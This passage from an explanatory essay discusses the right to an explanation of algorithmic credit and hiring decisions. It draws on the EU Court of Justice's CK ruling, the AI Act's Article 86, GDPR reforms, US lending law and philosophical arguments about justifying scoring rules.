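But the court did not adopt the requirement that CK be able to verify the link between the method and her score, so she is entitled to a true explanation but may not be able to tell whether she has received one. The court noted that she has a separate right to check her personal data. That right would help her find a wrong date of birth but not a wrong formula.

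The Court of Justice only interprets EU law in cases like this, so the Vienna court still had to decide what CK would get. More than five years had passed since the agency lost in 2019.

### Other legal duties

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). This seems to include decisions that a person makes with a system's help, such as Herbert's decision about April, whereas the right CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. *EU AI Act Article 86* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev), a guide for companies, summarises the duty as explaining the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it. An employer that buys a hiring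 algorithm may therefore have to explain design choices that it didn't make and may not know about.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July an amending law known as the AI omnibus postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For uses including recruitment and creditworthiness, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm COBALT. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law postponed the requirements in the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But one of the postponed sections contains the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. For now, someone in CK's position would be safer relying on the GDPR.

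The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The changes White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) mainly concern AI training, sensitive data and cookies, and the member states rejected a narrower definition of personal data. That definition matters here because the right of access covers only personal data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Workers have a particular interest in the outcome. Turki, in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* series (2026), notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. Turki also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which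 the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders who refuse a loan to give the applicant a statement of reasons in an adverse-action notice. This requirement is close to the minimalist account, since a lender can state reasons by naming a few features, such as a short credit history. The statement need not include the choice of target or the way the lender encoded the application. The Act covers credit, so Nora could not use it to find out why she didn't get a job.

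### Why anyone owes an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral basis for such rights in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). As Buijsman summarises it in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, her argument rests on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests. People need to plan ahead under the rules that others apply to them, and to hold someone to account when those rules are unfair or go wrong. They can't do either without information about the rules, so they have a right to an explanation.

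CK needs to know what would raise her score so that she can plan, and a counterfactual explanation may be enough for that. To hold the agency to account, she also needs to know whether its rule is defensible.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas concentrate on this need in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), where they separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can describe its rules in a way that people can follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. If CK learns that people at her address lose ten points, she understands the rule but still can't tell whether it is reasonable. Selbst and Barocas think that laws such as the GDPR and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act deal almost entirely with inscrutability. To judge whether a rule is justified, people often need to know how the developers built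 the model and why they made the choices they did.

This is one of the best arguments for telling people about design choices, because it doesn't depend on whether mathematics explains anything. It also shows why more mathematics might not help. From the formula, CK could learn exactly how many points she lost for her address, but not why the agency thought addresses should count.

Critics of the demand for explanations think accuracy is enough. Buijsman connects this view with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial, for example, sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold a version of the critics' view that sets a demanding standard of reliability. They would reject a system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces even if it did well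 in tests, because experts have good reason to think faces do not reliably indicate criminality.

That standard already requires someone to examine the representation. The objection to the face system is that its features are unsuitable, and its test results can't show this. So these critics can deny that CK needs an explanation, but they can't consistently deny that an expert should know which features the agency used and why.

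Buijsman also replies that explanations improve results over time. CK might accept every fact the agency holds about her but dispute what it infers from them, and she can't do this well without knowing the inference. If she is right, the agency can correct the rule for everyone. Another objection does not depend on results. The legal philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie argue that a just procedure gives defendants a chance to be heard even when the court would reach the right result without hearing them. CK arguably deserves the same chance, and to use it she needs to know what she is answering.

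This does not entitle everyone to an explanation of every output. Buijsman describes a health insurer that used an algorithm to automatically approve claims that scored high enough. Employees examined the rest without the algorithm's help and paid many of them. Customers whose claims were refused could get an explanation from the employee who had decided, and the others had nothing to contest. Karlan and Kugelberg's complaint that a general right to explanations is often unnecessary seems fair here, but it has much less force in CK's case because no employee seems to have reconsidered her application.

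### Reducing a person to a percentage

People objected to automated decisions for similar reasons well before language models became common. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues showed people in the UK fictional refusals, such as a driver being denied the cheapest car insurance. Each refusal came with either no explanation or one of four kinds: how much each feature counted, what change would have reversed the decision, a similar past customer, or statistics about people in the same groups.

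In the laboratory part of the study, 19 people thought aloud as they read. The paper's title comes from one participant, who complained that the system ignored the man's "actual ability, success or whatever". Others objected that the system left out important facts or gave no chance to negotiate. Kasirzadeh's complaint about Nora's dignity is similar, and a better explanation of the output would not answer that complaint or the participants' objections.

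The researchers then tested the explanations online. In one experiment, each of 325 people saw one kind of explanation or none, and the kind of explanation made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people compared all four kinds for the same decision. They judged the explanation that cited a similar customer less favourably, especially compared with the one that described what would have changed the result. This result gives some support to the method the Court of Justice later suggested, although people can prefer an explanation without learning more from it.

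In the first experiment, people's judgements of whether the process was fair correlated more strongly with whether they thought the factors were appropriate (0.60) than with whether they understood the process (0.40). These are only correlations, and the refusals were imaginary, but the results fit Selbst and Barocas's view that understanding a rule is not enough to make it seem justified. The researchers had also planned to include passengers whom an algorithm removed from overbooked flights, but dropped these cases because nearly everyone in the laboratory thought them very unfair. Explaining the algorithm would probably not have changed their minds.

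### Plain reasons for some and mathematics for others

An obvious compromise is to give the person affected plain reasons and let a regulator or court see the mathematics. The ruling in CK's case already partly does this. The compromise suits both minimalists and maximalists, because CK gets reasons she can use and someone with the right training can examine the full account.

| Recipient | What they would receive | Main weakness |
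|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The features that mattered, the target variable in plain words, and what would have changed the result | She can't check whether it is true |
| Person reviewing the decision | The same, plus what the algorithm did not consider | He may simply follow the score |
| Regulator or court | The formula, the encoding, the training data and the means to rerun the algorithm | It may never look at her case |

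The compromise depends on somebody challenging the decision. The Vienna court had reason to doubt the agency because CK's information contradicted her refusal. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would probably have believed it, and no court would have seen the formula. A regulator therefore has to pick some decisions at random and compare the plain reasons with the calculation, rather than wait for complaints.

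The ruling provides for less than this. The authority or court receives protected information to decide how much of it CK may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority could use the information to check that the agency's explanation was accurate, and the Court of Justice did not expressly say that it could. But the GDPR gives data protection authorities a general power to obtain any information they need for their work, so an authority could check the explanation if it had the staff.

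It would also need more than the formula, since with that alone it could only confirm that CK's score was 45. To find out whether the points for each age band were reasonable, it would need the records the agency used to work them out and would have to repeat the calculation with different bands.

Finally, explanations should not be assigned strictly by type of person. The court objects to a bare formula because it isn't intelligible, but CK might be a statistician or might hire one, and the Vienna court's expert would presumably have understood the formula. Richard de la Tour allows companies to volunteer technical details if they also explain them. It would be better to give everyone plain reasons first, let anyone ask for more detail, and refuse only when disclosure would harm someone else, such as the other customers on a list of scores.

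### When another reasonable choice would have reversed the decision

Suppose the agency tests other age bands and finds that bands starting at 28 predict payment as well as bands starting at 30. CK would have got her phone under the bands starting at 28. It is not obvious whom the agency should tell about this.

Before it refuses CK, the phone company should know that her score of 45 depends partly on where the agency drew the lines between age groups, and that an equally good method gives her 60. It would then have a reason to look at something else, such as whether she has paid her previous phone bills.

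If the company still refuses CK, she should also know that an equally defensible calculation would have accepted her. The Court of Justice did not consider this question, but its reasoning supports telling her. The right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, and it is hard to think of a better ground for contesting one. The explanation could be short: "You scored too low because you are under 30. We could reasonably have drawn the line at 28, and you would then have passed. You can ask a person to reconsider."

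A company might object that almost anyone it refuses would be accepted under some alternative. If it tests five alternatives and each reverses 4 percent of its refusals, at most 20 percent of the people it refused would receive such a notice. With fifty alternatives, everyone might. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer propose letting people challenge an algorithm by suggesting a different boundary between acceptance and refusal, and Buijsman raises a related worry about this. He argues that nobody has a reason to adopt a system merely because it gives you the result you want. The objection is sound, but it can be met by settling the list of alternatives before anyone knows whom they would help. The regulator would be a better choice than the company to approve the list, because the company has an interest in keeping it short.

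The company can't tell CK about a reversal it never looked for, so a duty to tell her would achieve little without a duty to test for reversals. The GDPR may offer a basis for a duty to test. Richard de la Tour points to a passage in its preamble that calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and for measures to minimise the risk of errors. But if two sets of age bands are equally good, it isn't clear that choosing either is an error.

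How CK can use the information depends on what she was refused. A phone company can reconsider every customer whose result would have changed, because it has no fixed number of contracts to give out. An employer with one vacancy can't hire three applicants who would each have come first under some reasonable method. It could ask a person to choose among them on grounds the algorithm did not consider, or draw lots, but it could not honestly tell the other two that they were less suitable.
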